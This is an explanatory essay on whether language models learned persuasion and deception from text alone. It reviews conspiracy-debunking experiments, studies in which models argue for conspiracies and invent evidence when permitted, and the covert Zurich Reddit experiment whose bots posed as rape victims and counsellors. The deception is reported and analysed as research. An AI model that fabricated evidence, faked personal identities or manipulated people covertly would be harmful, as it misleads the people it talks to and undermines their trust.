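# Have language models learned to persuade and deceive without practice?

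## What does it mean to learn social skill without practice?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text, and chatbots like ChatGPT use one to write their replies. In controlled experiments, language models have often changed people's minds at least as well as human persuaders. They have also done well at some forms of debate, negotiation and deception. These are all part of social competence, which is skill at getting results through other people and includes judging what others think.

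People normally learn social skills by using them on one another. A language model gets most of its training from text that people have already written, and it talks to no one during that training. Some observers conclude that an AI could become socially skilled through reading alone, without practicing on real or simulated people. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as practice and on when in a model's training any practice happens.

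### How a language model is made

Training begins with pretraining, by far the largest stage. The developer gathers hundreds of billions of words or more from web pages, books and forums. The network processes a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (or, more precisely, every token, which may be a fragment of a word). If the actual next word had probability *p*, the error is −log *p*. Suppose a forum post begins "I quit smoking when my daughter" and the next word is "asked". A network that gave "asked" a probability of 0.02 has an error of about 3.9, and one that gave it 0.5 has an error of about 0.7. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this error over the whole collection. The error doesn't measure how a sentence affects a reader. The collection includes many arguments, some followed by the other side's reaction, but they were made by people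 rather than by the network.

This stage produces a base model, which will continue any text but is erratic as an assistant. All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example replies and trains the model to imitate them. In preference training, the model writes several replies to the same request, people mark the one they prefer, and training makes replies like it more likely. Human judgements are expensive, so developers often train a second network, the reward model, to predict them, and use it to score most of the replies.

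An interactive trial is an attempt that the learner makes on a live or simulated partner, with the result fed back to the learner. By that definition, pretraining contains no interactive trials, and supervised fine-tuning usually contains none, though it can come close. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, points out that developers can fine-tune a model on collections of human persuasion attempts, which might work like a reward for success. If a collection includes only successful attempts, the selection gives the model information about what works. If those attempts were the model's own, this is an interactive trial, even if the stage is called supervised fine-tuning.

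Preference training does consist of interactive trials, in which the model writes something, a person or a reward model reacts, and the reaction changes the network. A reward model is a simple case of simulation, an artificial setting (a modelled person, say, or a game) that stands in for real people during practice. In ordinary preference training, though, the model practises pleasing a rater who compares two answers, perhaps to a question about a tax form. That rater is not a persuadee, the person whose view a persuader is trying to change. Developers can also reward persuasion itself, and Jones and Bergen think this could lead a model to methods that its developers would not understand.

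When a chatbot adapts its answers to a person's objections within a conversation, it is using a skill it already has. Its weights stay fixed, so it starts the next conversation no more skilled than before. This becomes practice only if the company later trains the model on how the conversations turned out.

### Why researchers expected practice to matter

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) describes two ways for a machine to become good at a task. In the task-based approach, developers optimise it for that one task, as they did with systems for playing Go and StarCraft. In the generalisation-based approach, it handles a new task by reusing what it learned elsewhere. Ngo's examples are GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models. Humans mostly work the second way, since hardly anyone spends childhood practising their adult job. But Ngo traces the skills that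 humans reuse, including social skills, to evolution and upbringing, both of which involved a lot of interaction with other people.

One of Ngo's examples was the job of chief executive, for which there is too little data to train an AI directly, so the AI would have to rely on general skills learned elsewhere. Data are scarce because a company's large decisions take years to play out, and a simulator good enough to learn from would need believable employees, customers and rivals. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a rough simulator built as a test, in which language models ran a fictional startup for 500 days, setting its prices, marketing and budgets through a programming interface. Three models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8) finished with more than the $1 million they began with, and a program following fixed rules did better than all of them. Newer models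 have come out since. The test also covers far more than dealing with people, so a poor score may have little to do with social skill.

Ngo's argument leaves open where the general skills would come from. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) sketches one possibility, in which developers first train planning systems among other artificial agents, a form of simulated practice, and then fine-tune them on the tasks that lack data. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) gives a more general reason to doubt that models could learn these skills from existing records. Language models learned from decades of writing on the internet, but no record of real-world interaction exists on that scale, and no model, however large, can learn from data that nobody has. This argument seems stronger for physical skills than for social ones, because people conduct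 much of their social life in writing and write at length about the rest.

Simulated people may not behave like real people. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes an example from Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players make and break alliances. Researchers at Meta trained an agent for a version of the game without messages. The agent learned only by playing against itself and saw no human games. It exceeded human performance in the two-player version, but did extremely badly when it played with bots that had learned from human games. Burtell and Woodside conclude that the quirks of human decisions can confound an agent trained without human data. This is good evidence against practising on crude stand-ins. It is weaker evidence for practising on people, because the agent lacked human data, which pretraining supplies in bulk.

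The remaining option is feedback from real people, which would be fairly inexpensive to collect for short conversations, despite the usual complaint that it is slow, costly and noisy. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes estimated in *Risks from AI persuasion* that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour to hold 30 million ten-minute chats with an AI and then report their opinions, or a little over $3 a chat. Noise is harder to fix with money. Barnes notes that an opinion reported straight after a chat is short-term, and that people do not always believe what they say they believe. Evidence of lasting change that affects what people do is much harder to gather in quantity. The case for expecting practice to be a bottleneck is therefore weak for a ten-minute argument with a stranger, but much stronger for a job like chief executive, Ngo's example, where one attempt can take years.

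### Forecasts of early persuasion

The best-known forecast that persuasion would arrive early came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In a social media post of 25 October 2023, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". But three years earlier, Kokotajlo (2020) had predicted in *Persuasion Tools* that progress would probably be "gradual and slow", with people's defences improving alongside it.

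Altman's post concerned timing and did not say what kind of training would produce the skill. Barnes's essay discussed both. Barnes took the possibility of early persuasive AI seriously largely because persuasion is easy to practise, with short conversations and plentiful feedback. Barnes also guessed that much of persuading most people comes down to standard tactics, rhetorical flourish and a show of belonging to the right group, which a model could pick up by imitation. Even so, Barnes put only a 15% chance on highly persuasive AI arriving at least a year before AI capable of long-range planning, and called the figure made up.

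The engineer Eric Jang's essay *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021) comes closer to predicting skill without practice. Jang argued that a system trained on large and varied data may generalise to the behaviour a developer wants more easily than the developer could optimise for it directly. He was writing about machine learning in general, not social skill in particular. If his argument also applies to social skill, a model that has read enough arguments, negotiations and quarrels might be able to persuade someone just by being asked to. Jones and Bergen list this among the ways a model could come to act persuasively, since it can learn from text that persuasion follows an instruction to persuade.

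### The argument and its two readings

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument for skill without practice runs:

1. Language models match or beat people at social tasks.
2. They reached that level without interactive trials.
3. So social skill needs neither simulation nor practice.

The first premise can be tested by experiment, and in some experiments AI has beaten expert persuaders. The second is true of base models by definition, but doubtful for the chatbots that researchers usually test, because those are trained on feedback after pretraining. The argument concerns only what the AI itself has to go through, so the second premise still matters even though the people who wrote the training text had practised on each other for years. The AI gets their experience as text, without trials of its own.

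The conclusion has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is that an AI can learn some social skills from text alone. One clear case would establish this, such as a model that changes minds as well as a competent person does, despite having had no persuasion feedback in its training. The strong reading is that an AI can learn every social skill that matters from text alone, including those a person needs to run a company, hold a coalition together or deal with an opponent who learns. No number of successes in short chats would establish this, and one important skill that an AI couldn't learn this way would refute it. The step from 1 and 2 to 3 is therefore much safer on the weak reading, but the larger predictions about AI handling people and institutions depend on the strong one.

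Practice might make a persuader better, or get it to the same level sooner, even where text alone would have been enough. An experiment in which extra feedback improves a model therefore shows that practice helps, but not that it is needed, so the weak reading could still be true.

### Reasons, manipulation and deception

A speaker can change someone's mind honestly or dishonestly, and the experiments often mix the two. Jones and Bergen use "persuasion" for any influence that works through a person's thinking or decision-making and that the person could in principle resist. It includes rational persuasion, which openly uses evidence and sound argument, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how the person decides. They define deception as manipulation that works by producing false beliefs.

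Suppose a chatbot is arguing that a city should charge drivers to enter the centre. If it presents accurate traffic counts from cities that have tried this, it is using rational persuasion. If it notices that the reader is lonely and hints that supporters of the charge make better friends, it is manipulating. If it invents a study, it is deceiving. Jones and Bergen call this strategic deception when the falsehood depends on instructions or incentives, so that the same model would have given the true figures if told to inform. A model may also invent the study by mistake, which is known as hallucination. They count that as deception too, in a broad sense, because the reader is equally misled. They also say there may be no clear line between these categories when a model uses facts selectively, for example by mentioning only the traffic counts that favour its side without stating anything false.

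None of these definitions requires the model to intend anything, which avoids a long dispute over whether language models have intentions. Burtell and Woodside likewise count as persuasion any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs, which includes persuasion that nobody planned. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman said that accidental persuasion by AI worries him more than an intentional takeover.

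### How researchers measure persuasion

Most experiments on persuasion compare ratings. Imagine that 400 people rate their support for the driving charge from 0 to 100. Researchers pick half of them at random to chat with a model that argues for the charge. The other half, the control group, chat with the same model about cooking. Then everyone rates the charge again. Say the first group's average rises from 40 to 52 and the control group's from 40 to 43. The effect of the persuasion is

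(52 − 40) − (43 − 40) = 9 percentage points.

The control group's ratings can change for reasons unrelated to the model's arguments. People reconsider when they are asked a question twice, or they guess what the researchers are hoping for. Without the control group, researchers would attribute all 12 points to the model.

Comparing a model with human persuaders requires a third group, in addition to the model group and the control group. If average ratings rise from 40 to 49 among people who talk to a human campaigner and by 3 points in the control group, the campaigner's effect is 6 points. A model with a 9-point effect then leads by 3 points, and claims that AI is more persuasive than people depend on this lead. Some studies count actions or choices instead of ratings. If 30% of the persuaded group and 24% of the control group sign a petition, the effect is 6 percentage points, but this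 is a difference in the share of people who acted and does not directly measure how far anyone's opinion moved. Averages can also mislead, since a 9-point effect might mean that everyone shifted by 9 points, or that a fifth of the people shifted by 45 and the rest did not move.

The rating would rise just as much if the traffic study were made up, so researchers who want to know whether a model persuaded honestly have to check its claims separately. A rating taken a minute after the chat also doesn't show whether the change will last. Researchers usually address this by asking the same people again weeks later. It is better to ask the control group again too, because opinions drift in that time even without a chatbot.

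## Can a chatbot talk people out of conspiracy beliefs?

In one of the best-known experiments on AI persuasion, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. They followed the participants for two months and checked whether the model's claims were true. Many psychologists had thought that evidence could do little to change such beliefs, because people hold them to satisfy needs such as a sense of control. The researchers suspected that the evidence had been too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people who believe the same one may do so for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal doesn't address most of what any one person has in mind.

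### The 2024 experiment

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained what evidence had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the answer into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who gave a real conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or more.

The researchers then randomly assigned about 60% of these believers to discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. They gave the model each person's description, evidence and rating, and instructed it to persuade the person that the theory was unsupported. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. The other 40%, the control group, talked to the same model about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. Afterwards, they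 rated the same sentence again.

Among those who discussed their theory, belief fell by about 20% of its starting rating, so someone who began at 80 would end at about 64. In the original analysis, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first of two studies, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, 27% of the believers who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

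The researchers asked the first study's participants to rate their beliefs again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. About 14% did not complete the follow-up. If all of them had returned to their original ratings, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

The conversations also weakened belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed. Participants in the first study rated 15 well-known theories before and after. For theories that a person had believed at the start, ratings fell by 9.4 points in the treated group and 3.3 in the control group. Some fall is normal when researchers pick out high ratings and ask again, so the conversation accounts for about 6 of the 9 points. The gap between the groups was still 5.3 points two months later.

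A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims the model made in example conversations about 11 kinds of conspiracy theory, and rated 127 true and one misleading. This is reassuring, although the check covered a small part of more than a thousand conversations.

### The correction

In 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the article, a notice that warns readers but does not retract the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had found two problems. They had applied the rules for screening participants inconsistently in the manuscript and the analysis code, and an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. They sent the journal a corrected analysis and said the results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The journal was still evaluating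 that analysis when it published the notice.

On 29 September 2026 the researchers placed corrected data in the public repository Dryad, under the title *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. After the corrected screening, 748 believers remain in the first study and 1,346 in the second. The main analyses use the 2,044 who gave a rating both before and after the dialogue, compared with 2,190 in the original article. The archive's summary still gives a fall of about 20% that persists after two months. These figures are more reliable than the more exact ones above, including the 16.8 and 12.3 points, which come from the uncorrected analysis.

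In Retraction Watch's article *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the effect in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. An error in one dataset therefore matters less than it would if the finding rested on that dataset alone.

### Which parts of the conversation mattered

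In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out whether the effect depended on the chatbot's facts, its politeness, its attention or the large amount of fluent text it produced. They randomly assigned 1,290 believers to one of eight versions of the experiment, all using GPT-4. The last column gives the average fall in belief on the scale from 0 to 100.

| Version | What was different | Fall in points |
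|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing (a close copy of the 2024 conversation) | 10.9 |
| Inform only | An instruction to inform, without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | An instruction to be brief, which halved the length of the replies | 13.8 |
| Open aim | A warning that the AI would try to change the person's mind | 9.1 |
| Debate | A description of the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| General statement | A rated sentence that left out the person's own evidence | 13.3 |
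| Early rating | A first rating before the person went into detail | 10.3 |
| No facts | An instruction to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the no-facts version clearly weakened the effect. An earlier version of *Just the facts*, with 1,297 participants, had described the no-facts version's effect as null. The newer analysis finds a small fall in belief, though part of that may be drift, since belief in a control group in a second study fell by 1.4 points without any discussion of the theories. The other rows are less precise than they look, because each comparison with the baseline could reliably detect only a difference of 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the effect. A friendly tone or a neutral image might therefore contribute a few points without being detected.

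The second study, with 903 believers and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether the conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the usual dialogue and by 11.8 points after a single message written for that person. After accounting for the control group, the single message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. Most of the effect therefore came from the first reply to what the participant had already written, and answering objections as they arose added little or possibly nothing.

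Seeing the AI as a neutral authority was not the main reason people changed their minds. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that people with low trust in AI still lowered their belief by about 11 points. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect persisted when participants thought the AI was a human. A separate team's paper, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), concluded that chatbots reduce belief in health conspiracy theories despite being perceived as AI, not because of it.

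These results count against Barnes's guess that much of persuasion is standard tactics and rhetorical flourish. In the no-facts conversations, GPT-4 told many more stories and appealed more to empathy, but had little effect. This may be due as much to GPT-4's lack of skill as to the weakness of stories. A preacher or a good salesperson might do far better under the same restriction. If building rapport takes practice, we would expect a model that had never practised it to fail in this way, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

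### Antisemitic theories and breaking news

Conspiracy theories about Jews seem harder to dispel, because they are centuries old and tied to prejudice. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one such theory. They used a model from another company, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One group discussed their theories with the model, and a control group discussed working from home with it. A third group read a notice, without counterarguments, that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

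The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the control group and by 9.3 compared with the bare notice. The comparison with the notice is useful because people who only wanted to look less prejudiced could also have lowered their ratings after reading it. About half of the immediate change was still detectable more than a month later. Participants overall did not become more favourable towards Jews. The 266 who had started out unfavourable did, by 7.3 points, but a direct comparison within this group a month later found no significant difference. The study replicates the earlier result with a new topic and model, but it is not an independent check because Costello, Pennycook and Rand were all on the team.

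Rabb and colleagues also counted the reasons that people gave. Among 112 participants who discussed the "Great Replacement", a theory about a plot to displace white populations, 60% of the supporting claims were each made by only one person, so no campaigner could prepare a leaflet that answered them all. A human debunker would need to have read about every claim already or stop to look things up, whereas the model could respond at once.

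A chatbot's advantage should shrink when little is known about an event yet. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the fatal shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with Google's Gemini models lowered belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat. The effect was smaller than for older theories, although these participants also held their beliefs less firmly to begin with. The conversations lowered belief more than a sheet of 15 sourced facts did, by 5.6 points in the Trump study and 6.5 in the Kirk study.

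In the Trump study, where almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on facts than it does with older theories. It devoted more of its text to urging caution while information was scarce, asking people what would change their minds, and pointing them to reliable sources. This adjustment seems sensible, but the researchers did not vary these tactics at random, so it isn't clear that they caused the change in people's beliefs. The model also had trouble with recent events. In 34 conversations in the Kirk study, it told people that Kirk had not been murdered.

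### When the model argues for the conspiracy

In four studies reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false.

The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for a conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against one, and the difference in size was not statistically significant. The ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards, had similar effects, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9.

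The fair comparison for the 13.6-point rise is with the other group in the same study. Comparing it with the falls in the 2024 study would be misleading, because the people in that study were believers with high ratings, while these people were undecided, with an average rating of 55. The study of undecided people had no control group with an unrelated chat, but any drift that affected both of its groups equally would cancel out of the 25.7-point gap between them.

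However, 16% of people moved 40 points or more toward the model's position when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. A second conversation that corrected the model's false claims also reversed the increase in belief, leaving people 5.8 points below where they had started.

Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points and left the fall at 11.0. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, the model didn't really do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. When it did comply, it was less persuasive than without the instruction, though it could still raise belief by choosing true facts that misleadingly supported the theory.

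In the last study, the researchers gave newer models explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points, and more than 80% of the claims Gemini and Grok made for the theories were false. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points.

### Knowledge or social skill?

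Talking someone out of a belief counts as a social skill, but factual knowledge could explain most of the effect in these experiments. A librarian with perfect recall might lower people's belief in conspiracies without being good with people.

Knowing the facts is not quite enough, as the fact sheet shows. The model has to work out which reasons a person's belief rests on and choose evidence that addresses them. That takes some understanding of how the person thinks, though perhaps no more than a good teacher needs to mark an essay. Tailoring arguments to the person's values seems to add less. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) had an AI fact-check claims of fraud in the 2020 election with 1,802 Republicans who believed them. Arguments tailored to a person's values worked no better than arguments tailored to the person's information.

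The experiments on raising belief are harder to explain by a model's knowledge of the facts, because it can't be drawing on that knowledge when it makes facts up. It has to produce something that the particular person will find plausible. People in the first of those studies even rated the arguments for conspiracies as slightly stronger than the arguments against. Fabricating good evidence still requires wide knowledge of what real evidence looks like, but it is closer to skilled lying than to looking up facts.

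The 2024 study suggests, but does not establish, that social skill can develop without practice. GPT-4 Turbo had no known training in debunking, yet it answered thousands of personal arguments that no developer could have anticipated. However, it was not a base model, and feedback on ordinary questions may have taught it to be clear, patient and polite. The study did not test a version without post-training, so it does not show how much pretraining alone would have achieved.

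The study also had no human persuader, so it can't show that the model is more persuasive than people. Costello and colleagues suggest in *Just the Facts* that humans might do about as well if they could supply comparable evidence. If so, the model's advantage would be its memory and speed.

The researchers also handled several of the harder social parts of persuasion before the model wrote anything. In their survey, participants stated a belief they might have hidden from a stranger and gave their evidence for it. The researchers paid them to take part, so the model didn't have to get their attention. Outside a study, someone has to do all of this, and Costello and colleagues thought it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a chatbot.

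## What did the secret Reddit experiment show?

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written arguments on the discussion site Reddit, through accounts that looked like ordinary users. They compared how often these arguments and those of real users changed someone's mind. This avoided two limitations of the 2024 conspiracy experiment, which had no human persuaders and used paid participants who knew they were talking to an AI. The Zurich researchers have stayed anonymous and never published a full paper. Their results come from an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, which they wrote while the experiment was still running.

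### The forum and its deltas

The experiment took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. Someone posts an opinion, explains it and invites others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge some part of the view. If a comment leads the poster to reconsider, the poster awards it a delta, named after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for change. Researchers have studied the forum for years because people seldom write down which argument moved them. *I understand your perspective* (2026), for instance, uses an archive of 20,626 posts from before 2016, when no language model could have written the comments.

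A poster can award a delta without giving up their original view. In one discussion that the Zurich researchers reproduce, the poster argued that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more than others. Another user suggested raising pay for all teachers instead. The poster awarded a delta, agreeing that every teacher should earn enough to make the job competitive, but may still have wanted physics teachers to earn more than English teachers. The researchers report no follow-up, so it isn't known how long the changes lasted.

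### How the researchers produced a comment

A program first removed posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, which the models might lack. It then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. These two conditions used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In the community-aligned condition, the researchers used only GPT-4o, which they had fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas before the experiment.

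The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and a language model picked a winner through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and one of the accounts posted it after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes.

The results therefore describe a system that writes 16 replies and keeps one. Few people would write that many for a stranger on Reddit, and the researchers don't report how well a single unranked reply would have done. The tournament wasn't practice, because its results never changed the models' weights, but it may have had some of the same effect by filtering out weak replies before a real person saw them.

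### The success rates

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts and analysed 478 of them, leaving out those that had since disappeared from the forum. The success rate is the share of comments that won a delta.

| Condition | Success rate | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98th | 96th |
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99th | 98th |
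| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88th | 75th |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2–3% | – | – |

To calculate the percentiles, the researchers found the success rate of each user who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The generic condition's success rate was higher than about 98% of these users' rates. Experts were the users in this group who had also won at least 30 deltas before that year began. Users could meet that standard through persistence as well as skill, since someone who succeeds with one comment in 50 would have 30 deltas after 1,500 comments.

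The personalised condition beat the generic one by only 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Guessing who the poster was seems to have helped little, if at all. Similarly, tailoring arguments to people's values added nothing in the study of election-fraud claims.

More than half the posts disappeared before the analysis. If posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining ones would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. The published rates imply about 70 deltas among the 478 posts, assuming the three groups were similar in size. Even if the missing posts had produced no deltas, the AI's overall rate would be between 6% and 7%, more than twice the human rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a broader count of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or just under 8%. The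 AI probably still did better than humans, but its rate may be closer to three times theirs than to six.

### Training on comments that had won

The community-aligned condition is the most relevant to whether social skill needs practice. Jones and Bergen had suggested that fine-tuning a model on successful persuasion attempts might work like a reward for success. In this experiment, the condition with that fine-tuning had about half the success rate of the generic condition. With groups of similar size, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, so the difference is probably real.

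The researchers don't explain the poor result. One possible reason is that the model learned to write like the people it imitated, many of whom may have won a delta partly through luck, by replying to a poster who was already wavering. A model that copied such comments perfectly would do better than the average user, as this one did, but could easily do worse than GPT-4o did before the extra training.

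The choice of training examples may have made this worse. The researchers trained the model on winning comments and, as far as the abstract shows, did not contrast them with losing ones. If winning and losing comments both use sarcasm and forum slang, a model trained only on the winners will learn these as readily as whatever persuaded the poster. The researchers said they aimed to match the community's style and unwritten norms.

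The two conditions also differed in more than fine-tuning. In the generic condition, the tournament drew on replies from three companies' models, whereas the community-aligned replies all came from the fine-tuned GPT-4o. Some of the gap may come from this narrower choice. Comparing the fine-tuned GPT-4o with ordinary GPT-4o would have better isolated the effect of fine-tuning.

So the result is evidence that training on other people's successful comments doesn't automatically make a good model more persuasive. It is much weaker evidence about learning through interactive trials. All the training comments predated the experiment, so no model learned from whether its own comments won deltas.

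The generic condition gives some support to the weak reading of the argument, that an AI can learn some social skills from text alone. Its models had no known training in winning deltas, but they did better than almost all users who had commented on the forum at least 30 times in the previous year. However, they were post-trained chatbots rather than base models, and their pretraining data probably included many of the forum's arguments and showed which ones had won deltas.

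### Was 2.7% a fair human baseline?

People's success rate of 2.7% was low partly because they were competing with one another. In the archive that *ARGUS* (2026) analyses, a post received about 50 comments on average. Few posters could weigh 50 replies with equal care, let alone be persuaded by many of them. Users also comment for reasons other than persuading the poster, such as to make a joke or argue with somebody else. The researchers reduced this second problem by counting only direct replies to the poster, and by giving a reply credit for any delta in the discussion beneath it.

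The researchers also found that the AI's advantage remained after they accounted for how quickly each comment appeared, but they don't report adjusting for effort. The AI's comments had a median length of 226 words, and each was chosen over 15 alternatives. The comparison with experts is more informative here, because people who have won 30 deltas are presumably trying to persuade at least some of the time. But they still choose how much effort to put into each reply, and nobody paid them to do their best.

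People could also choose which posts to answer, while the bots answered posts that a program had filtered. The random assignment supports comparisons among the three AI conditions, but not between the AI and people. A fairer test would be to pay skilled writers to answer a random sample of the same posts, with enough time to draft and revise.

### Invented lives

The bots often lied about who they were. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, they posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another bot claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy.

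In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) examined 1,532 of the bots' comments that the forum's moderators had released. They used a language model to label the comments and found that 42.9% claimed a personal identity for the writer and 64.7% appealed to first-hand experience. About three quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research. By contrast, earlier work had found that most human counterarguments on the forum made no claim to authority.

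The release doesn't show which condition each comment came from. But if the three conditions were of similar size, some comments outside the personalised condition must have used false identities, because 42.9% of all comments did and the personalised condition produced only about a third of the total.

A bot can invent a personal experience to support any argument, while an honest user is limited to what actually happened to them. Nobody knows how much this helped, since the researchers didn't randomly vary whether the bots used invented experiences. In the no-facts version of the conspiracy experiment, GPT-4 told many stories and had little effect, but those participants knew that an AI was telling them. On Reddit, the poster could take a story as a firsthand account.

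If the false identities produced much of the advantage, the experiment would be poor evidence that AI argues better than people, because a person willing to lie could use the same method. It would still be evidence of social competence, since it takes skill to invent a witness whom a particular reader will believe. The bots also passed as people fairly well. The researchers wrote that no user had raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. However, Deccan Herald's *University of Zurich scientists made Reddit users AI test subjects* quotes Reddit's chief legal officer as saying the company had detected many of the fake accounts.

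### An audience that had asked for arguments

The bots tried to persuade only people who had invited counterarguments. These people had chosen the topic, written out their reasons and joined a forum where admitting a change of mind earns respect. Most people whom campaigners or companies want to influence have done none of this.

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation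 moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points.

The Reddit bots argued openly but concealed that they were AI, whereas Kalla's participants used a chatbot that concealed its attempt to persuade them. That chatbot may also have had few chances to persuade, since most people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. On r/ChangeMyView, the poster had already raised the topic and was waiting for replies, so we can infer little from the 17% success rate there about how the same comments would affect people who hadn't asked for them.

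### The ethics dispute

Before the experiment, the university's ethics committee called the plan exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The advice wasn't binding. The researchers didn't tell users about the experiment while it was running, and contacted the moderators only in March 2025, after it had ended. They also broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and gave the profiling model a prompt that falsely stated that users had consented. When the moderators made the experiment public on 26 April, the researchers apologised for breaking the rule but argued that the topic's importance justified the study and that disclosure would have made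 it unfeasible. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

The university formally warned the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal and declined to block publication. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish and, as Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported, permanently stopped using the data. The university promised an investigation and stricter reviews. Neither it nor Reddit appears to have announced an outcome since. Because the researchers withdrew the study, it never went through peer review, and outsiders can't check the 478 observations behind the success rates. They can confirm from the released comments what the bots wrote, but not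 which condition worked best.

### OpenAI's tests on old posts

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion on the same forum without experimenting on its users. OpenAI collected persuasive human replies to existing posts and had its models write their own replies. Human raters then read a post with one reply and scored the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, a safety report from January 2025, says that GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all reached the 80th to 90th percentile of human replies across 3,000 ratings. The latest published result appears to be in the *Deep research system card* from the following month. Deep research, a system that searches the web and writes long reports, scored in the same range. By then, OpenAI had seen no model score above the 95th percentile.

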